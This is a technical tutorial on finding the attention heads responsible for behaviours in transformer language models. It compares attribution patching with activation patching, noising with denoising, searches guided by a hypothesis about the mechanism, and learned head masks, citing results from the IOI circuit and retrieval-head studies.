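Patching every head takes a long time in a model with thousands of them. Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a linear estimate. If $M$ is the metric, $a_h$ is the head's output in the current run and $a_h^*$ is the output that patching would put in its place, the estimated effect is:

$$\hat\Delta_h = (a_h^* - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_h}$$

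One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at once. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, while ordinary patching takes another forward pass for every intervention.

Pinier and colleagues compared the two methods on the same trials in Llama-3.1-70B. The effect sizes had a Pearson correlation of .983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50, and 91% of their top 150. But the rank correlation over all heads was only .60.

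These figures are consistent because the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, while the rank correlation gives every head equal weight. The gradient identifies the strong heads but misorders many of the weak ones. Pinier and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient for selecting high-scoring heads, but warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

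Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison in two models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was .946 and the rank correlation was .972. For $\pi_{0.5}$, changing the direction in an instruction had a negative effect under real patching, but attribution patching gave it the largest positive effect of any change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored individual connections between components and found a much weaker match, with $R^2 = 0.27$ and estimates about twice the true size.

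The softmax in attention is one known cause of error. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in a query or key barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A real patch makes a large change and can move the weight to another token, an effect the gradient can miss. *AtP* (2024) avoids these false negatives for queries and keys by calculating the actual change in attention weights and using the gradient only for later steps.

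More generally, the linear estimate fails when the metric curves between the old and new activations. If $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses this term to predict where attribution patching fails. It classifies IOI in GPT-2 as a case where the method is already accurate, and IOI in Pythia-410M as one where the patch moves activations too far for the approximation to hold.

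The paper also offers a second-order correction, but it needs at least two backward passes per head and prompt, while actually patching a head needs only one forward pass. For weak heads, it is therefore better to use the gradient to make a generous shortlist, then patch the heads on it. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the single-head patching score, so it would miss whatever that score misses.

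### Why noising and denoising disagree

A head's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing when the head is patched. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, analyzes this dependence. The analysis separates one head from "the rest", which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through that head, such as the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The head and the rest can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible outcomes. $Y_{rh}$ denotes the metric when the rest is in state $r$ and the head is in state $h$, where 1 means clean.

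Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result the natural indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the head. This gives the pure indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

The difference between them is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

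So noising measures the pure effect plus an interaction. The interaction is positive if the head does more when the rest of the model is clean, and negative if it does less. The names vary between fields, so it is safest to check which run a study started from. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it with the rest of the system in the baseline state, which matches denoising here.

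Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what controls the size of the interaction. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives over the region between the four outcomes, then:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

The interaction is zero if the head or the bypass does not change, or if their effects add. It can be large when the two prompts are very different and the later layers respond nonlinearly. It resembles the error term for attribution patching, except that one of the two changes is in the rest of the model.

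The formula explains why the first study of this kind saw little difference between the two directions. On one of their datasets, Vig and colleagues changed a single pronoun, from "she" to "he", so both changes were small. They found that the natural and pure effects were nearly equal and assumed no interaction. With less similar prompts, the two rankings can have little in common:

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
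|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that does well on compiled models may still struggle with a trained one.

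### The heads that each ranking misses

The IOI circuit shows which kinds of head each direction overlooks. These values come from 1,000 prompt pairs with three-name corruption, and the ranks are out of 144:

| Head | Role | Noising (rank) | Denoising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
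| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | −0.024 (128) | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.451 (7) | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the heads that write the answer. Almost all of L9H9's effect disappears when the rest of the model is working, and L9H6 appears harmful. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising.

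Backup heads and L10H7's copy suppression are both part of the reason. Noising L10H7 normally raises the logit difference, but lowers it by 0.27 once the Name Movers are gone. The interaction between L10H7 and the three Name Movers is therefore about 1.52, compared with 0.60 for the most responsive backup head.

Denoising has the opposite weakness, in that it assigns almost no importance to heads early in the chain. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 remains there under denoising. The corruption partly explains this. A restored S-Inhibition head can redirect the Name Movers' attention, but this has little effect because the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John".

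The two rankings together cover more of the circuit than either does alone. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' published values, the top 26 heads under noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 under denoising include 14. Together they include 23. The other three have strongly negative scores, so they appear at the bottom of both rankings. A shortlist of the top 26 and bottom three heads from each ranking would contain the whole circuit and at most 19 other heads. This is encouraging, but the shortlist depends on the circuit's size, which a researcher would not know in advance. The comparison also leaves out any circuit heads that the original study missed.

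Knowing the right heads is still not enough to predict what they do as a set. For a set $C$, the joint effect of noising is:

$$E(C) = \sum_{h \in C}\mathrm{PIE}_h + \sum_{h \in C}\mathrm{INT}_h + \text{interactions within } C$$

For the 26 IOI heads, the published values sum to 3.51 for the pure effects and 2.15 for the single-head interactions. The measured joint effect is 4.75, so the interactions within the set must total −0.91. This total is modest, but it combines positive and negative terms that partly cancel.

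The same arithmetic explains why knocking out the circuit does more damage than ablating every head. The interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads is −2.52, which outweighs the 1.44 of damage from noising those 118 heads alone. Full ablation did less damage than the circuit knockout on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result is not due to a few odd prompts.

### An eight-head example

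A small invented model shows exactly what single-head scores can and cannot find. It has eight heads, A to H, each with the value 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The output is the sum of four parts:

- 2 if A and B are both clean
- 2 if C or D is clean
- 2 if at least two of E, F and G are clean
- 0.3 if H is clean

The clean model therefore outputs 6.3 and the corrupted model outputs 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* applies the same reasoning to a single AND gate and a single OR gate, which correspond to the first two parts.

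| Heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head | Single-head interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| C, D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| E, F, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Noising C changes nothing because D is still clean, so noising misses both C and D. Denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses both A and B. Using both directions finds A, B, C, D and H.

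Neither noising nor denoising one head at a time finds E, F or G. Noising E leaves F and G clean, which is enough to produce the three heads' shared part of the output. Denoising E gives only one clean head of the three, which is too few. All three heads look irrelevant and rank below H, although their shared part of the output is almost seven times as large as H's. More prompts would not help, because the true single-head effects are exactly zero.

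Testing heads in pairs solves the problem. Noising any two of E, F and G removes the full effect of 2, and restoring any two in the corrupted model recovers it. Since neither head in a pair has an effect alone, the whole effect comes from their interaction.

A variation that needs fewer tests is to noise the heads in order and leave each one corrupted if that doesn't lower the output. A and B stay, because removing either lowers the output by 2. C is removed, which makes D essential, and E is removed, which makes F and G essential. The search takes only eight tests and ends with A, B, D, F, G and H, which together keep the output at 6.3. However, it misses C and E, and a different order would have missed different heads. Running the search in several orders and combining the results would recover all eight.

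Heads in trained models rarely behave as perfect switches. Noising E might cause a drop of 0.05 instead of zero. That would make E detectable in principle, but detecting such a small effect requires many prompts.

An informal experiment in a forum post gives a possible real example of heads that work together. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and a single pair of prompts. The clean prompt listed four fruits, repeated three of them and left the model to supply the fourth. The corrupted prompt repeated a different three, which changed the answer. Restoring the attention output of layer 12 recovered 79.9% of the gap in logit difference between the two prompts. Restoring either head 4 or head 9 in that layer alone recovered 17.2%, so the two would recover 34.4% together if their effects added. Restoring both recovered 74.8%.

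The post suggests that one head uses the other's output, but heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can read the other's output. If the interaction is real, later layers must produce it. One prompt pair is too few to estimate the error, and the layer's MLP also recovered exactly 17.2%, a coincidence that needs checking. The numbers are best treated as an illustration. They do show that the direction of patching can matter, because zeroing all 16 of the layer's heads in the clean run left 92.6% of the logit difference.

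### Interaction as a diagnostic

One response to these problems would be to remove the interaction and rank heads by their pure effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against this, because it would discard the early heads in the IOI chain. They propose using the interaction as a diagnostic instead. Its sign and size, together with the pure effect, separate three patterns in the IOI circuit:

- A negative interaction marks heads that contribute less when the rest of the model is working, such as the Name Movers.
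- A positive interaction with a pure effect near zero marks heads that depend on others, such as the Induction heads.
- A positive interaction with a negative pure effect marks heads that hurt performance, such as the Negative Name Movers.

This information takes little compute to get, since it only requires running both noising and denoising. A large interaction is a sign that a head's rank will change with the prompts or with the state of other heads.

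The eight-head example shows that a small single-head interaction does not rule out strong interactions between heads. E, F and G each have a single-head interaction of zero, yet they interact strongly with one another. The single-head measure only compares a head's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is corrupted. E matters only when exactly one of F and G is clean, so the measure misses it.

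L11H2 in the IOI circuit is a similar case. Its single-head interaction is 0.002, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but its interaction with the three Name Movers is 0.596. Screening for heads with large single-head interactions would have excluded L11H2.

The sign of an interaction can also be misleading. The Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive single-head interactions, but their interactions with the S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. These patterns could be interpreted only because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when a function is spread over many components, the interactions become mixtures that are hard to interpret. They describe measuring interaction as "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search", though they hope it can guide such a search.

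Measuring interactions between chosen pairs is more informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the early MLP layers that GPT-2 small uses in the greater-than task, which an earlier study had described as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess indicates that the two layers overlap in function, which a pure chain would not produce.

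### The cost of testing combinations

Testing every pair or triple of heads would reveal groups like E, F and G, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. For a model with 1,024 heads, 1,000 prompt pairs and an assumed speed of 100 forward passes per second, the search would take:

| Sets tested | Number of sets | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 2.8 hours |
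| Pairs | 523,776 | 524 million | 61 days |
| Triples | 178,433,024 | 178 billion | 57 years |

Testing all the pairs could be feasible with enough hardware, though each pair would also have to pass a much stricter significance test. Testing all the triples is impractical for most purposes, and a redundant group may have more than three heads. If five heads do a job that any one of them could do alone, noising has no measurable effect on that job until all five are corrupted.

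Testing only combinations from a shortlist would make the search manageable. Fifty candidate heads form 1,225 pairs, which would take about 3.4 hours to test at the same speed, and 19,600 triples, which would take about 2.3 days. But a shortlist based on single-head scores would leave out E, F and G. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had an account of what the Name Movers did, and so knew which heads to knock out first.

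## Searching from a hypothesis about the mechanism

A hypothesis about how a model might do a task, like the one that led to the backup heads in IOI, can guide the whole search. Researchers work out what a head would have to read and write to take part, then shortlist the heads that fit, even if each one changes the output only slightly on its own.

This is a hypothesis-driven search. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to mediation analysis, because researchers have to design the clean and corrupted prompts around a guess about the behaviour. For example, the three-name corruption for IOI is based on the assumption that the repeated name matters. But once the prompts exist, mediation analysis ranks heads only by how much they change the output. From here on, the term refers only to searches in which the hypothesis also determines which heads to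 test.

### From a hypothesis to a shortlist

A usable hypothesis specifies what information moves, from which token, to which token, and in what form. For the last step of IOI, the hypothesis might be that a head at the end of the sentence reads from the name that appears once and writes that name to the output.

The form is easy to get wrong. The S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from "John", but their signal could be the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in outputs from sentences that changed one and kept the other. Let $s_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. Let $s_{\text{tok}}$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The results then roughly follow:

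$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The contrast is greater for the Induction and Duplicate Token heads, which feed the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the position information in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the name information caused less than 8%. Someone searching the early layers for heads that carry the name would have been looking for the wrong information.

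With the hypothesis in this form, the search has five steps:

1. Predict what a participating head must attend to and what it must write.
2. Turn the prediction into a score and calculate it for every head on one set of prompts.
3. Fix the shortlist before running any ablations.
4. On new prompts, ablate each listed head alone and then the whole list together, and compare the results with matched random sets.
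5. Ablate the heads that seem to do the same job, and test the remaining candidates again in the damaged model.

For a candidate $c$ and a group $G$ that seems to do the same job, step 5 measures:

$$E(c \mid G) = E(G \cup \{c\}) - E(G)$$

If $c$ stands in for the heads in $G$, this is much larger than its effect in the intact model, $E(\{c\})$.

In the eight-head example, single-head tests could not detect E, F or G. But if a hypothesis predicts that all three write the same information, ablating them together reveals their joint effect of 2 in one test.

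Scoring takes little computation. An ordinary forward pass produces every head's attention weights and output, so one pass per prompt is enough to score them all, whereas patching needs a pass for each head. The shortlist also makes it practical to test combinations. Ten heads form 1,023 possible sets, so testing all of them takes about as long as testing the 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B one at a time.

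### The discovery of the backup heads

The IOI study is the historical model for this method, although it followed the steps in a different order. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To find the heads that write the answer, they needed to measure each head's direct effect on the output, excluding any effect that passes through later heads.

Path patching measures a head's direct effect on the logits. It gives one head its output from the corrupted prompt, holds every other head at its clean output, and lets only the MLPs and normalisation respond. The resulting change in the logits is the head's direct effect. Sending the change to a later head's query, key or value instead shows which earlier heads that head depends on.

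Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, raised the logit difference most. On average they gave 0.59 of their attention to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these "Name Movers" copy whichever name they attend to. Two tests supported this. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers then passed the residual stream at each name through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

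Knocking out all three heads reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, although the model should fail without them if they do the copying. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the path patching with them knocked out and found heads whose direct effects had grown. They kept the eight that did not belong to another class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

The eight "Backup Name Movers" behave in four ways. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attend and write much like Name Movers even in the intact model. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 favours "John". L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes in the opposite direction.

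So a search for heads that attend to "Mary" and copy her name could find the first four without knocking out any heads, although noising ranks them only between 15th and 128th. The other four don't fit that prediction, and finding them required removing the Name Movers first. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

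### Scoring what a head writes

The usual score for a head's writing is direct logit attribution. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector for the correct answer and $u_{y'}$ the one for a wrong answer. Up to the final normalisation, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference at position $i$ is:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = (u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot W_O v_j$$

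The second form splits the contribution by source token, which lets a researcher check both parts of a hypothesis. A term is large only if the head attends to token $j$ and its output from that token supports the answer.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that fills in number grids with Sudoku-style rows, columns and boxes. The hypothesis was that individual heads each enforce the rules for one region. Head L4H6 attended mainly to digits in the middle columns, and direct logit attribution showed that it lowered the scores of digits already present there and raised the scores of missing digits. Mean-ablating it changed the targeted logits by 1.426 and the control logits by −0.170.

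Direct logit attribution can also be badly wrong, because it measures only what a head writes, which later components may remove. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) gives an example from GELU-4L, a four-layer model. On prompts such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", head L0H2 seemed to favour the model's first choice, "bottom", over "top". But its attribution changed little when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from unrelated text of the same length. The same replacement severely reduced the attributions of four other high-scoring heads, as expected if those heads were responding to the prompt. The paper connects L0H2's misleading score to erasure, in which later heads cancel its output.

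One safeguard is to recalculate the attribution on prompts without the task information and subtract the result from the original score. A head like L0H2 then loses most of its score.

### Finding heads that retrieve by meaning

Gema, Alex and Minervini used this kind of score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) to find heads that retrieve facts from long documents. Wenhao Wu and others introduced the standard score for these "retrieval heads" in 2024. It is used to identify heads that attend to a token just as the model outputs the same token. That works for copying, but a question may require the model to read "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki", the person the document connects with it. Gema and colleagues hypothesised that the relevant heads read from the passage containing the fact (the "needle") and write in the direction of the answer, whatever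 words they read.

At answer step $t$, the contribution from source position $j$ to the correct token $y_t$ is:

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{tj}\; u_{y_t} \cdot W_O v_j$$

If the needle has $m$ tokens and the head can attend to $N$ positions, the score is the average over all answer steps of:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The second term is the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. Subtracting it filters out heads that raise the answer's score no matter which text they attend to.

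The researchers tested the score in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle. They ablated the top-scoring heads by replacing their queries with average ones, so where the heads attended no longer depended on the question. The table shows the result for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials. ROUGE-L measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the intact model scored 0.401.

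| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Logit-contribution score | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Token matching, scored on literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every number of heads tested. Removing the top five heads by logit contribution lowered it only to 0.321, so most of the drop came from removing many heads together.

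The second row is the fairest comparison, because its score differs from logit contribution only in leaving out what the head writes. Logit contribution's advantage is less consistent there. It did clearly better in three models, about the same in two, and worse in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads by logit contribution left a score of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the top 20 by attention score.

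The method also risks circularity because it picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so ablating them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To rule this out, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer from outside the needle, and performance barely changed. But by the formula, a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit. If the bottom 50 include such heads, removing them would help the model and offset some of the damage from removing the others.

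Better evidence comes from other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads left arithmetic and recall of memorised facts near normal, but lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy also fell from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. These results show that the heads matter for using long contexts. Their role isn't limited to retrieval by meaning, because the ablation also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models.

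Since the score counts only what a head writes directly to the output, it can miss heads that prepare information for later ones. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten from activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore interpret their list as heads that matter as a set, not necessarily individually. The random heads used for comparison came from all layers, while the selected heads were mostly in late layers in several models, so a layer-matched control would strengthen the joint result.

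### Writers and cancellers

A hypothesis can also predict the direction of each head's effect. This matters when heads oppose one another, because ablating them together might show no effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied this problem in three Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This Wang is not the lead researcher on IOI.

Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" task, the hidden rule was a comparison, such as whether the numbers added up to more than 7. In the "modular" task, the rule was whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The main measure was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

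Wang used separate prompts for each stage. The first 192 were used to calculate each head's direct logit attribution, minus its average when the labels in the examples were shuffled. The shortlist combined the heads that were sensitive to the labels with those that had the largest raw attributions, giving 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and task. At least 20 of these were chosen by raw attribution alone, which left few places for heads with weak raw scores.

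The next 200 prompt pairs assigned the roles. Both prompts in a pair had the same final question, but their examples followed different rules. Wang restored each head's direct path to the output in the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the gap to the clean prompt this recovered:

$$d_h = \text{average of } \frac{R^{\text{direct}}_h - R^{\text{corrupted}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corrupted}}}$$

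Here $R$ is the main measure, and the average includes only pairs with a gap above 0.5 nats. Heads that passed a significance test counted as "writers" if $d_h$ was at least 0.05 and as "cancellers" if it was −0.05 or lower. In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, $d_h$ ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 for the eight writers and from −0.05 to −0.22 for the six cancellers.

With the roles fixed, Wang zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. The table shows the change in nats:

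| Task and model | Writers zeroed | Cancellers zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

The predicted direction was right for both groups in all six cases. In the first row, removing all 14 heads together changed the result by only 0.002 nats (95% confidence interval −0.068 to 0.071), so a researcher who ran only this joint test would wrongly conclude that the heads carry no task signal.

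The near-perfect cancellation depends on the replacement value. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their means instead of zero, removing both groups lowered the result by 0.17 nats, with an interval that excluded zero. The separate effects kept their signs in every case, so they are more reliable than the exact balance between them.

Ranking heads by the absolute size of their ablation effects would have given confusing results. On the hierarchical task, the top 20 heads from each of the three models together included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

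Zeroing the cancellers also improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the intact models scored only 54.6% to 60.8% on questions with two possible answers, so these heads are interfering with a task the models can barely do. Accuracy was an unreliable guide to the writers' role, because mean-ablating the writers on the modular task raised accuracy in all three models even though it lowered the average support for the correct label.

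Heads that hinder one task can also help another. In Pythia-410M, zeroing the hierarchical task's cancellers lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56 when the task was to give a word's opposite. It is unclear how many of the shortlisted heads are function-vector heads in the original sense, because Wang did not compare the shortlist with one from Todd and colleagues' procedure.

### Task recognition and task learning

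A hypothesis that divides a task into parts can produce a separate score for each part. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) does this for classification from examples, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". It divides the task into task recognition, which is identifying the possible labels, and task learning, which is working out which label fits the new text.

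A task recognition head should write mostly in the directions of the labels, without necessarily favouring the right one. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the labels' unembedding vectors span, and $a_h$ the head's output at the last token. The task recognition score is:

$$\mathrm{TR}_h = \lVert P a_h \rVert$$

A task learning head should separate the correct label $y$ from the wrong labels $y'$. Its score divides the average separation by the task recognition score:

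$$\mathrm{TL}_h = \frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } a_h \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert}$$

A made-up example shows why attribution to the correct label alone isn't enough. Suppose the two labels have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1. The first head adds 3 to both logits, and the second adds 0.1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 0.1 from the other. Attribution to the correct label is 3 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, although only the second helps the model choose between the labels. Their task learning scores are 0 and 1.41, respectively.

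Because of the division, the task learning score measures the direction of a head's output and ignores its size. This makes the score useful for finding weak heads, but a head with a negligible output can also score high if that output happens to point in the right direction. Ablation is needed to distinguish such heads from weak heads that contribute to the task.

In Llama3-8B, Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of heads by each score and averaged the results over seven datasets. Removing the task recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the task learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

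The researchers then changed the prompts so that one of the two jobs no longer applied. When they scrambled the letters in the example texts, the model could no longer learn which texts went with which labels, and removing the task learning heads made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the task recognition heads had much less effect. This second result supports the division between the two kinds of head, but it also suggests that the selected heads recognise particular kinds of label and that other heads handle the new ones.

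Attention patterns provide an independent check because neither score uses them directly. Task recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while task learning heads attended more to the new text, as the hypothesis predicts. Induction heads mostly resembled task recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for task recognition, but only at about the top 50% expected by chance for task learning.

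### How the search goes wrong

Starting from a hypothesis has two main advantages: it requires fewer tests, and the resulting shortlist comes with an explanation. It can also identify a weak head by what the head reads and writes, even if ablating it has little effect. But those two main advantages disappear if the hypothesis is wrong, and a wrong hypothesis can still produce a convincing list.

Attention patterns are a common source of mistakes. Kadem and Zheng warn that a head with a plausible pattern may have no causal importance. For example, when Gema and colleagues ablated the top five heads from token matching on NoLiMa, ROUGE-L rose from 0.401 to 0.428, even though these heads seemed to be reading the answer.

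Relevant heads can also have attention patterns that look unrelated to the task. The cancellers in Wang (2026) gave 15% to 29% of their attention to the commas and spaces between items, so a search based on attention might dismiss them as formatting heads. But for 20 of the 27 cancellers (counting a head once for each task), most of the attribution came from the examples and the question. When Wang shuffled the value vectors among source tokens and left the attention weights unchanged, the strongest canceller in each case lost 52% to 83% of its negative attribution. This test is useful because it changes the information a head reads from each token without changing how much the head attends to that token.

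Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an even less obvious pattern in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. In a passage about Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which supported the idea that the head was responding to a mismatch between countries. So before rejecting a head for reading from what looks like the wrong token, researchers should check what earlier heads have written there.

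Confirmation bias is harder to control, because people tend to test the cases that gave them the idea. Luger and colleagues had seen a head connect the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and their analysis of examples suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Another head helps select answers to multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't describe its behaviour precisely enough to test it.

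A hypothesis should be specific enough to fail, and researchers should write down its predictions before testing them. Luger and colleagues first considered whether the head that responded to "Ivory" linked sports teams with their players, but examples contradicted this. They then guessed that the head attends to items that don't belong, and wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from elsewhere. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time, but the rule explained only part of what the head did in ordinary text.

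Another safeguard is to use a rival hypothesis to choose a shortlist of the same size. If ablating those heads causes as much damage, the result doesn't favour the original hypothesis. The retrieval study made this comparison with an attention-only score, and in half the models, measuring what heads write gave no clear benefit.

A description of a head's role should also name the task that revealed it. The head that joins the parts of a year also joins the parts of long words and helps measure the width of lines. Ablating it could therefore harm a task for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so controls on other tasks matter.

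The most serious weakness of searching from a hypothesis is that it can miss a mechanism nobody has thought of. To reduce this risk, researchers can examine both ends of a ranking, since heads that oppose the answer appear at the bottom. They can also ablate the whole shortlist and scan every remaining head again, much as Wang and colleagues did after removing the Name Movers. If the behaviour survives the ablation, the shortlist is missing some of the heads responsible.

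Even a well-tested account of a mechanism can miss combinations of heads from different classes. Wang and colleagues' circuit appeared complete when they removed one class of heads at a time, or random subsets. Their greedy search found sets of heads whose removal exposed large gaps in the circuit. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads and can be understood only by examining those heads together, though they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. A score that checks each head for a recognisable function would be poorly suited to finding such behaviours.

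## Learning a mask over all heads

Researchers can also search for a set of heads without first describing what those heads do. They attach an adjustable gate to every head and tune all the gates together by gradient descent, so the value of keeping one head depends on which other gates are open. For GPT-2 small, this replaces a search through about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets with an optimisation over 144 numbers, one per head, although it is not guaranteed to find the best subset.

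### The objective and one training step

Let $z_h$ be a head's output before the output projection, $r_h$ a replacement value such as zero or the head's mean output, and $g_h$ a gate between 0 and 1. The gated output is:

$$g_h z_h + (1 - g_h)\,r_h$$

The model's own weights stay frozen. Each gate is $g_h = \sigma(\alpha_h)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps it between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the numbers $\alpha_h$ to minimise:

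$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(g) + \lambda \sum_h g_h$$

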